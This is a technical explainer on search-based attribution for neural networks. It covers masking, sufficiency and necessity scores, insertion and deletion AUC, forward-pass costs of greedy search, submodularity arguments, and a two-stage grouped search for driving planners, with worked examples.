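# Faithfulness and running time in search-based explanations of neural networks

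## What a search-based explanation computes

A search-based explanation ranks the parts of an input by how much a neural network's output depends on each of them. An image classifier that labels a photograph "dog" returns the label and a probability, but doesn't show which patches of the photograph the label depended on. To find out, a search-based method hides some parts of the input, runs the network on the rest, and records the change in the output. It repeats this with other parts hidden until it can rank all the parts. Researchers use such methods on image classifiers, object detectors, captioning models, driving systems and language models that read long texts.

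The approach uses only inputs and outputs, so it works on any network that someone can run, but it is slow. For an image divided into 100 regions, *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 10,100 runs of the network for exhaustive greedy search, the most thorough version in common use. Much recent work aims to produce nearly the same ranking with fewer runs. The resulting ranking may be worse, and measuring how much worse requires some definitions.

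### From a picture to a ranking

To explain why a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the program first cuts the picture into n regions. These are usually superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels whose borders tend to follow the edges of objects. The *PhaseWin* experiments used 50 regions for classification, 64 for captions, and 50 or 100 for object detection. In a text, the regions might be sentences. The choice of regions limits the explanation's detail, because no search can tell apart two things in the same region.

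Next the program hides regions. A classifier expects an image of fixed size, so the program can't simply leave pixels out. It overwrites them with a baseline value, such as black, grey, or a blurred copy of the picture. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, write the masked image for a set S of visible regions as

x_S = m(S) ⊙ x + (1 − m(S)) ⊙ x₀

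Here x is the original image, x₀ is the baseline image, m(S) is a mask that is 1 on pixels in S and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Pixels in S keep their original values, and all others take their values from the baseline.

The program then runs the network on x_S and records one number, the response f(S). For a classifier, this is the probability of the class under study, which need not be the class the network chose. If the network misclassifies a photograph, for example, one can look for the regions that led to the wrong label or for those that favour the right one. For a captioning model, the response can be the probability of particular words.

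Finally, the program turns responses into a score F(S) and uses the scores to rank all n regions. The first t regions in the ranking are the prefix of length t. With 50 regions there are 2⁵⁰ possible sets, about a million billion, so no practical search scores them all. Exhaustive greedy search builds the ranking one region at a time, always adding the region that raises the score most. Faster searches also rank all the regions and differ mainly in which sets they score.

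### Sufficiency, necessity and the two-sided score

There are two natural ways to test whether a set of regions matters: keep only that set, or remove only that set. Writing U for all the regions and U∖S for those outside S, the corresponding scores are

Sufficiency: Suff(S) = f(S)

Necessity: Nec(S) = 1 − f(U∖S)

Two-sided score: F(S) = α · Suff(S) + (1 − α) · Nec(S)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the balance between the two tests. Some searches use sufficiency alone, which is the same as setting α = 1.

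Suppose the program has cut the dog photograph into four regions: the head (A), the body (B), the lawn (C) and the sky (D). With α = ½ and invented but plausible responses, the single regions score as follows.

| Region | Response with only this region visible | Response with only this region hidden | Sufficiency | Necessity | Two-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (head) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
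| B (body) | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C (lawn) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| D (sky) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |

The head ranks first by a wide margin. The sky has a necessity of 0.10, even though hiding it changes nothing, because the formula subtracts the response from 1 and the response on the whole picture is only 0.90. This 0.10 offset is the same for every set, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

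Either test can mislead when used alone. Suppose a second photograph shows two equally clear dogs. Either dog alone keeps the response high, so each has high sufficiency. Removing one barely changes the response because the other remains, so the necessity of each is close to zero. A search that used necessity alone would rate both dogs as unimportant at the first step. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that in systems that plan a car's path from camera images, the same pattern of high sufficiency and low necessity may mark only redundant background. High necessity with low sufficiency may mean that the masking disturbed the planner in some generic way. Their planner outputs a path rather than a probability, so they measure sufficiency as minus the distance between the original path and the path planned from S alone, and necessity as the distance between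 the original path and the path planned without S.

Checking sufficiency takes one run of the network per set, and computing the two-sided score takes two, so the table above required eight runs.

### Insertion and deletion, worked by hand

Once there is a ranking, someone has to grade it. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two measures that nearly all work on search-based explanation reports, though researchers dispute how well they capture faithfulness. Insertion starts from a fully hidden picture and reveals regions in ranked order. If the ranking is good, the response climbs early. Deletion starts from the full picture and removes regions in the same order, and a good ranking makes the response collapse early. The AUC (area under the curve) of each is the average response along the way. With regions of equal weight, the formulas are

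Insertion AUC = (1/n) · [f(P₁) + f(P₂) + … + f(Pₙ)]

Deletion AUC = (1/n) · [f(U∖P₁) + f(U∖P₂) + … + f(U∖Pₙ)]

where Pₜ is the prefix of length t. For the ranking A, B, C, D the responses run like this:

| Step | Visible during insertion | Response | Visible during deletion | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.60 | B, C, D | 0.40 |
| 2 | A, B | 0.80 | C, D | 0.10 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 0.90 | D | 0.05 |
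| 4 | A, B, C, D | 0.90 | nothing | 0.05 |

The insertion AUC is (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.80, and the deletion AUC is (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.15. If the ranking is reversed, so that the sky comes first and the head last, the insertion scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.90, which average 0.36. The deletion scores are 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.05, which average 0.59. Higher is better for insertion and lower is better for deletion, so the reversed ranking is worse on both measures.

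The height of the insertion curve at step t is the sufficiency of the prefix Pₜ, and 1 minus the height of the deletion curve is its necessity. So if both curves use the search's own baseline, the average two-sided score over all prefixes equals α · (insertion AUC) + (1 − α) · (1 − deletion AUC). In the example, that is ½ · 0.80 + ½ · 0.85 = 0.825. Yang and colleagues define the search problem as finding the ordering with the largest sum of F over its prefixes. A search therefore optimizes almost exactly the quantity later used to evaluate it, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't.

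Published numbers depend on conventions that are easy to miss. Some researchers weight each region by its area. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses trapezoidal weights and includes the starting point, where nothing is visible. This second convention would lower the insertion AUC on the dog photograph from 0.80 to 0.69 without changing the ranking or the network. The difference is (f(U) − f(∅)) / 2n, where f(∅) is the response to the fully hidden picture, so with 50 regions it would shrink to less than 0.01. That is still enough to make a comparison unreliable when two methods from different papers have similar scores.

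The choice of baseline also affects the result. The hand calculation used one baseline, but Petsiuk and colleagues use two. For insertion, they reveal regions on a blurred copy of the picture, because a sharp-edged patch on a blank canvas can itself look like an object. In their example, a classifier labels an oval patch as a balloon. For deletion, they overwrite regions with a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

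Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, derive that the insertion AUC equals 1 minus the deletion AUC whenever both use the same masking. This result depends on their formula for deletion, which removes the least important features first. When deletion removes the most important regions first, as above, the two measures carry different information, and their values of 0.80 and 0.15 do not add up to 1.

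### Gradient maps and random masking

A gradient map needs no search. After an ordinary run, a backward pass (the same procedure that computes the updates in training) gives the derivative of the output with respect to every pixel, and the map marks pixels with large derivatives as important. This takes very little computation, since it needs only one pass, or a few in more elaborate variants. But it requires access to the network's internals, which users of many commercial models do not have. A derivative also describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas hiding the dog's head is a large one. If the classifier's confidence is already very high, dimming the head slightly may hardly change the output, even when removing it would ruin the prediction. Møller and colleagues note that gradient methods are fast but usually have low faithfulness, especially on some architectures such as convolutional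 networks.

Random masking, as in RISE, does run the network on masked pictures, but it draws the masks at random without regard to earlier results. Each mask begins as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with every cell visible or hidden at even odds. The program enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, which softens the edges, and shifts it by a random amount. The importance of a pixel λ is then

importance(λ) ≈ [f(x ⊙ M₁) · M₁(λ) + … + f(x ⊙ M_N) · M_N(λ)] / (N · E[M])

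where N is the number of masks, M₁(λ) is the value of the first mask at that pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, if one ignores the soft edges this is just the mean response over all masks that leave the pixel visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one classifier and 8,000 for another. The number does not grow with the number of regions, because the method has no step at which it must compare them. The weakness is in the averaging. In the photograph with two dogs, both dogs get a high average and end up near the top together, while a search that has already picked the first dog finds that the second adds little to the sufficiency of the set.

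To compare such maps with a search, researchers add up the pixel values within each region and rank the regions by the result. In the *PhaseWin* tests on 5,000 correctly classified photographs, with the classifier CLIP ViT-L/14 and 50 regions, a plain gradient map reached an insertion AUC of 0.44, RISE reached 0.64, and exhaustive greedy search reached 0.82. RISE used 5,000 runs per image and greedy search about 1,736, so random masking doesn't always need fewer runs. But greedy search needs more runs as n grows. At 100 regions it needs the 10,100 runs mentioned earlier, while RISE still needs 5,000.

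### Counting the cost

The computation a search needs is usually measured in forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on one input. These runs take up most of a search's time, and their number, unlike the time in seconds, is the same on any machine. The time in seconds also depends on the network. Yang and colleagues timed the same greedy search on two driving planners and got 658 seconds per sample on GenAD and 6,361 on UniAD. RISE also took more than seven times as long on UniAD as on GenAD, which suggests that most of the difference comes from how long a single run takes rather than from how the search behaves.

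A count of forward passes normally covers only the search. Gu and colleagues, for instance, exclude the passes used afterwards to compute the insertion and deletion curves, since those only evaluate the ranking. They also give no count for gradient methods, because a backward pass is a different operation and there is no simple conversion between the two.

### Gap, retained share and recovered share

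Suppose a cheaper search has produced a ranking on the same regions and with the same masks as exhaustive greedy search. Let G be the insertion AUC of greedy search, M that of the cheaper method, and B that of some cheap baseline such as RISE. Three quantities describe the loss:

Faithfulness gap = G − M

Retained share = M / G

Recovered share = (M − B) / (G − B)

The two shares can give very different impressions of the same result. On UniAD, Yang and colleagues measured an insertion AUC of 0.876 for greedy search, 0.776 for their faster search, which ranks groups of regions first, and 0.735 for RISE, which uses random masking. The faster search's retained share is 0.776 / 0.876, or 89%, which suggests a small loss. Its recovered share, the part of greedy search's gain over RISE that it keeps, is 0.041 / 0.141, or 29%. On this planner and measure, the faster search leads RISE by less (0.041)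 than it trails greedy search (0.100), although Yang and colleagues write that it beats RISE by a wide margin and trails greedy search by a narrow one on every planner and every measure.

The retained share overstates how well a method does because it includes the part of the AUC that almost any ranking would reach. It also works badly for deletion, where a lower AUC is better, so a method that does worse than greedy search gets a share above 100%. The recovered share works for deletion too. On UniAD, the faster search recovers 99% of greedy search's advantage over RISE by deletion (the AUCs are 0.340 for RISE, 0.154 for the faster search and 0.153 for greedy search), but 29% by insertion.

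The recovered share depends on the choice of baseline. In the classification test above, the PhaseWin search scored 0.799, which is 87% of the way to greedy search's score with RISE as the baseline and 94% with the gradient map. A weaker baseline makes any method look better. When greedy search barely beats the baseline, the share means very little because its denominator, the gap between those two scores, is close to zero.

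Other methods can score higher than greedy search, because greedy search never examines most of the possible sets. In one test of locating objects from a verbal description, Gu and colleagues report scores of 0.8312 for PhaseWin and 0.8301 for greedy search.

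## Exhaustive greedy search and what it costs

Exhaustive greedy search starts with an empty set S and repeats three steps until no region is left:

1. For every region r outside S, compute the score F(S ∪ {r}).
2. Find the region with the highest score. It also has the largest marginal gain, F(S ∪ {r}) − F(S), because F(S) is the same for all candidates.
3. Add that region to S and to the end of the ranking.

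The search is exhaustive in the sense that step 1 covers every remaining region every time, including regions that scored close to zero a moment earlier. On the dog photograph with its four regions, the head (A) wins the opening round with a score of 0.60. The remaining rounds, again with invented responses and α = ½, look like this:

| Round | Candidate set | Response with only this set visible | Response with this set hidden | Two-sided score |
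|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 2 | A, C | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | A, D | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.925 |
| 3 | A, B, D | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.925 |

The ranking is head, body, lawn, sky. In this example, greedy search happens to find the best set of every size, so none of the other 23 orderings has a higher average score. Greedy search is not guaranteed to do this when there are more regions.

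### Counting the forward passes

At step t there are n − t + 1 regions left to try, so the full search tries n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 candidate sets. The two-sided score needs two forward passes per set, so a full ranking takes n(n + 1) passes, or 20 for the dog photograph. Storing earlier results hardly helps, because only four of the masked pictures come up twice, however large n is.

We can check the formula against the average pass counts that Gu and colleagues report for greedy search. The last column below gives the value of n for which n(n + 1) equals the number of passes.

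| Task and model | Regions requested | Passes by the formula | Passes reported | Regions implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, Grounding DINO | 50 | 2,550 | 2,548.8 | 50.0 |
| Classification, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 50 | 2,550 | 1,735.9 | 41.2 |
| Object detection, Grounding DINO | 64 | 4,160 | 4,132.7 | 63.8 |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64 | 4,160 | 4,168.6 | 64.1 |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64 | 4,160 | 2,931.5 | 53.6 |
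| Object detection, Grounding DINO | 100 | 10,100 | 10,100 | 100.0 |

The classification runs took relatively few passes because their images had fewer regions than the label suggests. They used SLIC, a standard superpixel algorithm that often returns fewer regions than requested. An image with 41 regions needs about 1,720 passes. The detection runs used a variant called SLICO, which came much closer to the requested number. The difference between the two caption rows seems to have the same cause. Gu and colleagues link the jump from about 2,930 to about 4,170 passes to the type of segmentation, and they name SLICO for the 3B model. The figure of exactly 10,100 may come from the formula rather than a count, since it is identical on every dataset while the 50-region averages vary.

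The right baseline for measuring speedups is therefore the reported number of passes, not the nominal number of regions. A search that needs 870 passes saves about half the work compared with 1,736 passes, but it would appear to save about two thirds compared with the 2,550 implied by "50 regions".

Doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples the computation, and the benefit can be small. In the detection experiments, going from 50 to 100 regions raised greedy search's insertion AUC from 0.520 to 0.546 on the MS COCO image collection. On RefCOCO, where the model locates an object from a verbal description, it rose from 0.728 to 0.742. Deletion AUC did not improve on either dataset.

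Stopping early also saves less computation than the share of skipped steps suggests, because the first steps have the most candidates. With n regions, the search has scored k(2n − k + 1)/2 sets after k steps. For 50 regions, finding the top 5 takes 19% of the evaluations in a full search, and finding the top 25 takes 75%. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, use greedy rankings as training targets and stop each search once the visible regions alone give the class a probability of 0.7. This works when a few regions suffice, but it doesn't produce the full ranking that insertion and deletion AUC require.

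### How the score changed between 2024 and 2026

Several of the current methods build on Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, who treated explanation as the problem of choosing k regions that together maximize a score. They tested the idea on face recognition networks and on a classifier of bird species. Their score is the sum of four terms with equal weights:

- Confidence is 1 minus the uncertainty that a separately trained network reports for the visible regions.
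- Effectiveness adds up, over the chosen regions, the distance from each one to the most similar other chosen region. It rewards variety.
- Consistency is the similarity between the network's internal features for the visible regions and the features of the target.
- Collaboration is 1 minus that similarity for the picture with the chosen regions removed.

Consistency and collaboration measure sufficiency and necessity, respectively, using internal features instead of output probabilities. Removing collaboration lowered insertion AUC on the bird dataset from 0.726 to 0.709 and raised deletion AUC from 0.061 to 0.081. Removing effectiveness made little difference on the bird dataset but lowered insertion AUC on one face dataset from 0.575 to 0.262. Confidence contributed less than 0.01 to insertion AUC on either dataset.

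In these experiments, Chen and colleagues cut each bird picture into 100 squares, ranked the squares with an existing attribution method, and grouped squares of similar rank into 25 regions. A region could therefore combine squares from different parts of the picture. Insertion AUC was 0.726 with these regions and 0.616 when the search ran on the 100 plain squares, so the quality came partly from the earlier attribution map and not from greedy search alone. The researchers name computation time as the method's main limitation, since smaller regions can improve the explanation but lengthen the search.

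Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, adapted the search to object detectors and cut the score to two terms. A detector outputs many boxes, each with a position and a confidence. For a target box, the sufficiency term, which they call the clue score, is

clue(S) = the largest value of IoU(target box, predicted box) · confidence, over all boxes predicted from S

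IoU (intersection over union) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The product is high only if some predicted box is in the right place and has high confidence for the right category. The collaboration score is 1 minus the same quantity, computed with S removed from the picture. Chen and colleagues include boxes of very low confidence, which a detector would normally discard. With only one or two regions visible, there may be no high-confidence box, and the search would have little to guide it without the weak ones. They also replaced the sorted squares with superpixels, 100 per image by default. On MS COCO, their insertion score was 23.7% above that of D-RISE, which applies random masking to detectors.

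EAGLE carries the same design over to multimodal language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, take the answer that the model gave to the full picture and keep its wording fixed. For each chosen token (a word or part of a word), they record the probability p that the model assigns to it given the visible regions, the question and the preceding words of the answer. Their score is

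F(S) = sum over tokens of p(token | S visible) + sum over tokens of [1 − p(token | S hidden)]

A user can choose to explain a whole sentence or a single word. For the word "banana" in a caption, the search looks for image regions that make "banana" likely when visible and unlikely when hidden.

Chen and colleagues say EAGLE needs ½n² + ½n inferences, but that formula counts candidate sets, and each set requires two forward passes. Across four models and two tasks, EAGLE took between 5 and 21 times as long as two gradient-based methods. On captions by LLaVA-1.5 7B, it took 258 seconds, compared with 15 and 36 for the other two, and reached an insertion AUC of 0.597, compared with 0.530 and 0.529. It used less memory, 16 gigabytes compared with 37 and 48, because it doesn't store the data needed for a backward pass.

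MoXI, a method published in 2024, arrived at a greedy strategy from game theory. It draws on the Shapley value, which credits each region with its average contribution over all possible sets of other regions. Jiao and colleagues describe MoXI as measuring how pixels act together instead of evaluating each in isolation. A region's effect on its own is f({r}) − f(∅), and its interaction with the set S chosen so far is f(S ∪ {r}) − f(S) − f({r}) + f(∅). These add up to f(S ∪ {r}) − f(S), the marginal gain in sufficiency, so always choosing the region with the largest total is greedy search with α = 1. This procedure needs only n(n + 1)/2 runs, while an exact Shapley value requires a number that grows exponentially with n.

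### The (1 − 1/e) guarantee

Much of this work justified greedy search with a theorem that George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978. It has three conditions:

- The score of the empty set is zero. Subtracting a constant can always arrange this.
- The score is monotone, meaning that adding a region never lowers it.
- The score is submodular, meaning that a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it.

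If all three hold, the first k regions that greedy search picks satisfy

F(greedy set of size k) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · F(best set of size k)

where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. The proof is short. Suppose greedy search is partway through and still falls short of the best set of size k by some amount. Adding all k regions of the best set would close that shortfall, because the score is monotone. By submodularity, the gains from adding each of them separately sum to at least the shortfall, so at least one of them closes 1/k of it. Greedy search picks a region at least as good. Each step thus leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the shortfall, and after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ remains, which is less than 1/e.

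The bound applies to every prefix, so it would also apply to the average over prefixes. But it allows a loss of up to 37%, while the searches in the literature often differ by a few percent. So even where the theorem holds, it can't show that a greedy ranking is nearly optimal.

In *Less is More*, Chen and colleagues claim to prove that their four-term score meets the conditions. They assume that each region is small enough for a first-order approximation to describe its effect, and that every added region contributes to the explanation. For three of the four terms, this approximation makes the gain from adding a region about the same whatever is already visible. Such terms are additive, so the proof excludes by assumption the interactions that make the problem hard. The assumption of small regions is also doubtful for the bird images, where each region covered 4% of the picture. The proof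 for the fourth term, effectiveness, needs a further assumption, because a new region that resembles two earlier ones can lower the sum of distances.

Chen and colleagues make a similar claim for Visual Precision Search, again assuming that the added region contributes to the explanation, but real regions often don't. *Less is More* reports that a few regions can give the classifier more confidence than the whole image, so some of the remaining regions must lower the response. Chen and colleagues observe for EAGLE that a token's probability may rise and then fall as more of the image appears. They concede that their score "may not be strictly submodular", and Jiao and colleagues state that they don't rely on a formal guarantee.

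### Why a two-sided score is not submodular

Gu and colleagues proved that a two-sided score with equal weights is submodular only if it is additive. An additive score gives each region a fixed value regardless of what else is visible, so the regions could be ranked by scoring each one once.

The proof rests on a symmetry. With α = ½, the score is F(S) = ½ · f(S) + ½ · [1 − f(U∖S)]. Writing down the same formula for the complement U∖S and adding the two gives

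F(S) + F(U∖S) = 1 for every set S

In the dog photograph, the head scores 0.60 and the other three regions together score 0.40. Now consider the interaction of two regions i and j when the set S is already present:

I(i, j | S) = F(S ∪ {i, j}) − F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S ∪ {j}) + F(S)

A score is submodular exactly when this quantity is zero or negative for every pair and every S. Let S′ be the set of all regions other than i, j and those in S. The complement of S ∪ {i, j} is S′, the complement of S ∪ {i} is S′ ∪ {j}, and so on. Replacing each F in the formula by 1 minus the score of the complement gives

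I(i, j | S) = −I(i, j | S′)

Every interaction therefore reappears elsewhere with the opposite sign. If none is allowed to be positive, none can be negative either, so all are zero and the score is additive.

For example, the interaction between the dog's head and body is 0.85 − 0.60 − 0.30 + 0.075 = 0.025 when nothing else is present. When the lawn and sky are present, it is 0.925 − 0.70 − 0.40 + 0.15 = −0.025.

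The result applies directly to Visual Precision Search and EAGLE, which add their two terms with equal weights. For *Less is More*, it covers only the sum of consistency and collaboration, not the whole four-term score. The weights must be equal because the two interactions don't cancel for any other α. With α = 1, the score is just the network's response f. Gu and colleagues argue that f isn't submodular either, because some regions repeat each other's evidence while others become informative only in combination. Unlike the theorem, this claim is about how networks behave, and it could fail for a particular network and image.

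### Why greedy search may work anyway

Gu and colleagues suggest that greedy search succeeds because insertion AUC rewards an early rise in the response, and greedy search takes the largest available rise at every step. The sum of the scores over all prefixes makes this concrete. If d₁, d₂, …, dₙ are the marginal gains in the order of the ranking, then

F(P₁) + F(P₂) + … + F(Pₙ) = n · F(∅) + n · d₁ + (n − 1) · d₂ + … + 1 · dₙ

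The gains add up to F(U) − F(∅) in any order, so a ranking can only change how early they occur, and the earliest gains have the most weight. For the dog photograph, the gains are 0.525, 0.25, 0.075 and 0. The formula gives 0.3 + 2.1 + 0.75 + 0.15 + 0 = 3.3, or an average of 0.825, the value found earlier from the two AUCs.

Taking the largest gain first can still miss the best order when regions work only in combination. Suppose a classifier recognizes a bicycle from its two wheels. The road alone gives a response of 0.30, one wheel gives 0.10, the road with one wheel gives 0.35, and both wheels give 0.90, with or without the road. Greedy search on sufficiency alone picks the road first and reaches an insertion AUC of (0.30 + 0.35 + 0.90)/3 = 0.52. Starting with the wheels would give (0.10 + 0.90 + 0.90)/3 = 0.63.

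The two-sided score avoids this mistake. Hiding one wheel cuts the response from 0.90 to 0.35, so a wheel scores ½ · 0.10 + ½ · 0.65 = 0.375, while the road scores only ½ · 0.30 + ½ · 0.10 = 0.20. The search therefore picks one wheel and then the other. Chen and colleagues designed the collaboration score in Visual Precision Search for this kind of case. It guides the first steps towards regions that have little effect on their own.

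How often such combinations matter depends on the network. Under a monotone submodular score, the marginal gains of greedy search can only shrink from step to step, so the response curve flattens as it rises. Gu and colleagues plotted the curves of two detectors on the same image. The curve for Grounding DINO roughly followed this pattern, with some violations, but the gains for Florence-2 grew as more regions appeared. This comparison covers only one image, though the scores on whole datasets are compatible with it. With 50 regions, greedy search beat random masking on insertion AUC by 0.078 on MS COCO and 0.110 on RefCOCO with Grounding DINO, but by only 0.020 and 0.038 with Florence-2. Florence-2 also scored higher under both methods, which left less room for greedy search to improve on random masking.

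Gu and colleagues also construct a case in which a two-sided search gets no guidance. There are n regions in a row, and the response is the number of neighbouring pairs with exactly one region visible. Hiding a set produces the same response as showing it alone, so the two halves of the score cancel, every set scores the same, and the search may return any order. Showing the regions from left to right keeps the response at 1 until the last step, whereas showing every other region first raises it to n − 1. No image classifier behaves like this, but the example rules out a general guarantee for insertion AUC, even though this response is submodular.

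Greedy search is therefore a strong reference, but its distance from the best possible ranking is unknown. With 50 regions, it scores 1,275 sets, about one in a trillion of the possible sets. Scoring every set to find the true optimum is feasible for perhaps 15 regions (32,768 sets). PhaseWin scored slightly higher than greedy search in locating objects, so greedy search is not an upper bound either.

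## Ranking groups of regions before single regions

Exhaustive greedy search takes 6,361 seconds per sample on the driving planner UniAD, so 1,000 explanations would take one machine 74 days. Yang and colleagues wanted explanations for every sample in the validation part of a driving dataset, to test whether the maps can predict collisions. Planners are slow to explain because they take pictures from six cameras at once, which adds regions to rank, and because each forward pass takes far longer than one through an image classifier. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the greedy rule twice, first to groups of neighbouring regions and then to the regions inside each group.

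### A score for planned paths

The planner turns the six pictures into a path ŷ, which is a list of positions that the car should reach at successive moments. The program cuts each picture into superpixels with SLICO and pools the regions of all six pictures in one set U, so a patch from the rear camera competes directly with one from the front. If ŷ(S) is the path planned from S alone, the distance-based score mentioned earlier is

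F_suf(S) = −‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖

F_nec(S) = ‖ŷ(U∖S) − ŷ‖

F(S) = λ_suf · F_suf(S) + λ_nec · F_nec(S)

‖·‖ is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of all squared coordinate differences, and the two λs are weights. The path ŷ is the planner's output on the complete pictures, not the path a human driver took. The explanation therefore covers what the planner relied on, whether or not the plan was good.

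This score has no fixed range, unlike a probability. Let D be the distance between ŷ and the path planned with everything hidden. The score starts at −λ_suf · D for the empty set and ends at λ_nec · D for the full set, so the total gain that the search can distribute among the regions is proportional to D. If the planner would send the car straight ahead with or without the six pictures, D is close to zero and there is almost no gain to distribute. This could happen with planners that also receive the car's own speed, because hiding the pictures does not change that input. Yang and colleagues mention earlier criticism that such planners can rely heavily on the car's speed.

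### How the two stages work

The search has four steps:

1. Merge neighbouring regions into m groups.
2. Run exhaustive greedy search with the groups as units. In each round, score every remaining group together with the groups already chosen, and add the best one. This is the coarse stage, and it puts the groups in an order G₁, G₂, …, G_m.
3. Rank the regions inside each group Gⱼ, again by greedy search. All the earlier groups, G₁ to Gⱼ₋₁, count as already chosen and form a fixed prefix. This is the refinement stage.
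4. Join the m short rankings in the order of the groups.

Yang and colleagues motivate the design with the claim that planners attend first to a few connected parts of the scene, such as the next intersection or the area around the car in front, and only then to details such as lane boundaries. They cite earlier work for this claim and don't test it separately.

The fixed prefix matters because a region's marginal gain depends on which regions are already in the set. If refinement started from an empty set, regions that repeat the evidence of an earlier group could look important again. With the prefix in place, the gains of a group's regions add up exactly to the group's gain in the coarse stage.

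In the dog photograph, the choice of groups can change the final ranking. Suppose the head and sky form one group, and the body and lawn form the other. With α = ½, the head and sky together score 0.60 and the body and lawn score 0.40, so the head and sky go first. Refinement then orders the regions within each group, which gives the ranking head, sky, body, lawn. Its insertion AUC is 0.74, compared with 0.80 for exhaustive greedy search, because the sky now ranks above the body. If the head and body share a group instead, the two-stage search finds the same ranking as greedy search.

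Regions in the same group always end up next to each other in the ranking, so a useless region can rank early because of the others in its group. However, Gu and colleagues argue that grouping can stabilize the early steps of a search when the segmentation has split one piece of evidence into several regions.

To draw the final map, Yang and colleagues give each region its marginal gain in the joined ranking. In the example with the awkward grouping, the gains are 0.525 for the head, 0 for the sky, 0.30 for the body and 0.025 for the lawn. Sorting the regions by gain gives the greedy ranking of head, body, lawn, sky, and needs no further forward passes. Sorting won't always repair the ranking, since each gain is measured with a different set of regions already present. But because the map uses these gains, it can imply a different order from the search, and Yang and colleagues don't specify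 which order their insertion and deletion curves follow. In EAGLE, the greedy method for multimodal language models, the two orders can't conflict. Chen and colleagues lower the map's value at every step by the size of the gain, so the values never rise along the ranking.

### Why refinement can run in parallel

The prefix for group Gⱼ contains the same regions however refinement orders them, so refining one group cannot change the scores in another. Once the coarse stage has fixed the order of the groups, all m refinement searches can run in parallel.

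Greedy search can also score all the candidates in a round at once, but each round must wait for the previous one to finish. With 120 regions, it needs 120 successive rounds. The two-stage search with 20 groups of six needs 20 rounds for the groups and then 6 for the regions, or 26. With 12 groups of ten, it needs 22. This is about the minimum, since n regions in m groups take m + n/m rounds, and that sum is smallest when m is near the square root of n. With enough processors, the running time depends mainly on the number of rounds. On a single processor that is already fully busy, running in parallel saves no time, and the running time depends on the number of forward passes.

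### Counting the forward passes

Yang and colleagues give no formula for the number of forward passes. The formula and worked numbers here are derived from the steps above, assuming that n regions form m groups of equal size and that the score is two-sided, so each candidate set takes two forward passes.

The coarse stage is exhaustive greedy search on m units, which takes m(m + 1) passes. Each group contains n/m regions, so refining it takes (n/m)(n/m + 1) passes. Multiplying by the number of groups gives n(n/m + 1). The total is

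m(m + 1) + n(n/m + 1)

For 120 regions, or 20 per camera, exhaustive greedy search takes 14,520 passes. The two-stage search takes the following numbers:

| Groups | Regions per group | Coarse stage | Refinement stage | Total passes | Saving over greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 3,720 | 3,740 | 3.9 times |
| 12 | 10 | 156 | 1,320 | 1,476 | 9.8 times |
| 20 | 6 | 420 | 840 | 1,260 | 11.5 times |
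| 60 | 2 | 3,660 | 360 | 4,020 | 3.6 times |

With very few groups, nearly all the work is in refinement, because each group is still a large search problem. With very many groups, the coarse stage is itself almost a full greedy search. The two terms that matter are m² for the coarse stage and n²/m for refinement. Adding one more group raises the first by about 2m and lowers the second by about n²/m². These changes balance when 2m³ = n², so the best number of groups is close to

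m = (n²/2)^(1/3)

For 120 regions, this gives m = 19.3 groups of about six regions each. With this many groups, refinement takes twice as many passes as the coarse stage, and the two together take about 3m² passes, or 1.9 · n^(4/3). Doubling the number of regions therefore multiplies the number of passes by about 2.5, compared with 4 for exhaustive greedy search. The saving grows with n, from a factor of 6 for 50 regions in 10 groups (410 passes instead of 2,550) to a factor of 50 for 1,000 regions in 80 groups (about 20,000 passes instead of a million).

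Using somewhat more or fewer groups adds few passes. For 120 regions, 15 or 24 groups would take 1,320 passes, 5% more than the 1,260 for 20 groups. Groups of unequal size need more passes, because the work inside a group grows with the square of its size. For example, ten groups of three regions and ten of nine need 1,440 passes. Storing earlier results saves two passes per group, or 40 of the 1,260, because the coarse stage has already scored the set that results when refinement reaches the last region of a group.

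### What Proposition A.1 guarantees

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues prove that grouping preserves the (1 − 1/e) guarantee. Their Proposition A.1 assumes that F is zero for the empty set, monotone and submodular. It then follows that the score has the same properties when whole groups are the units, and that the first b groups chosen by the coarse stage satisfy

F(greedy set of b groups) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · F(best set of at most b groups)

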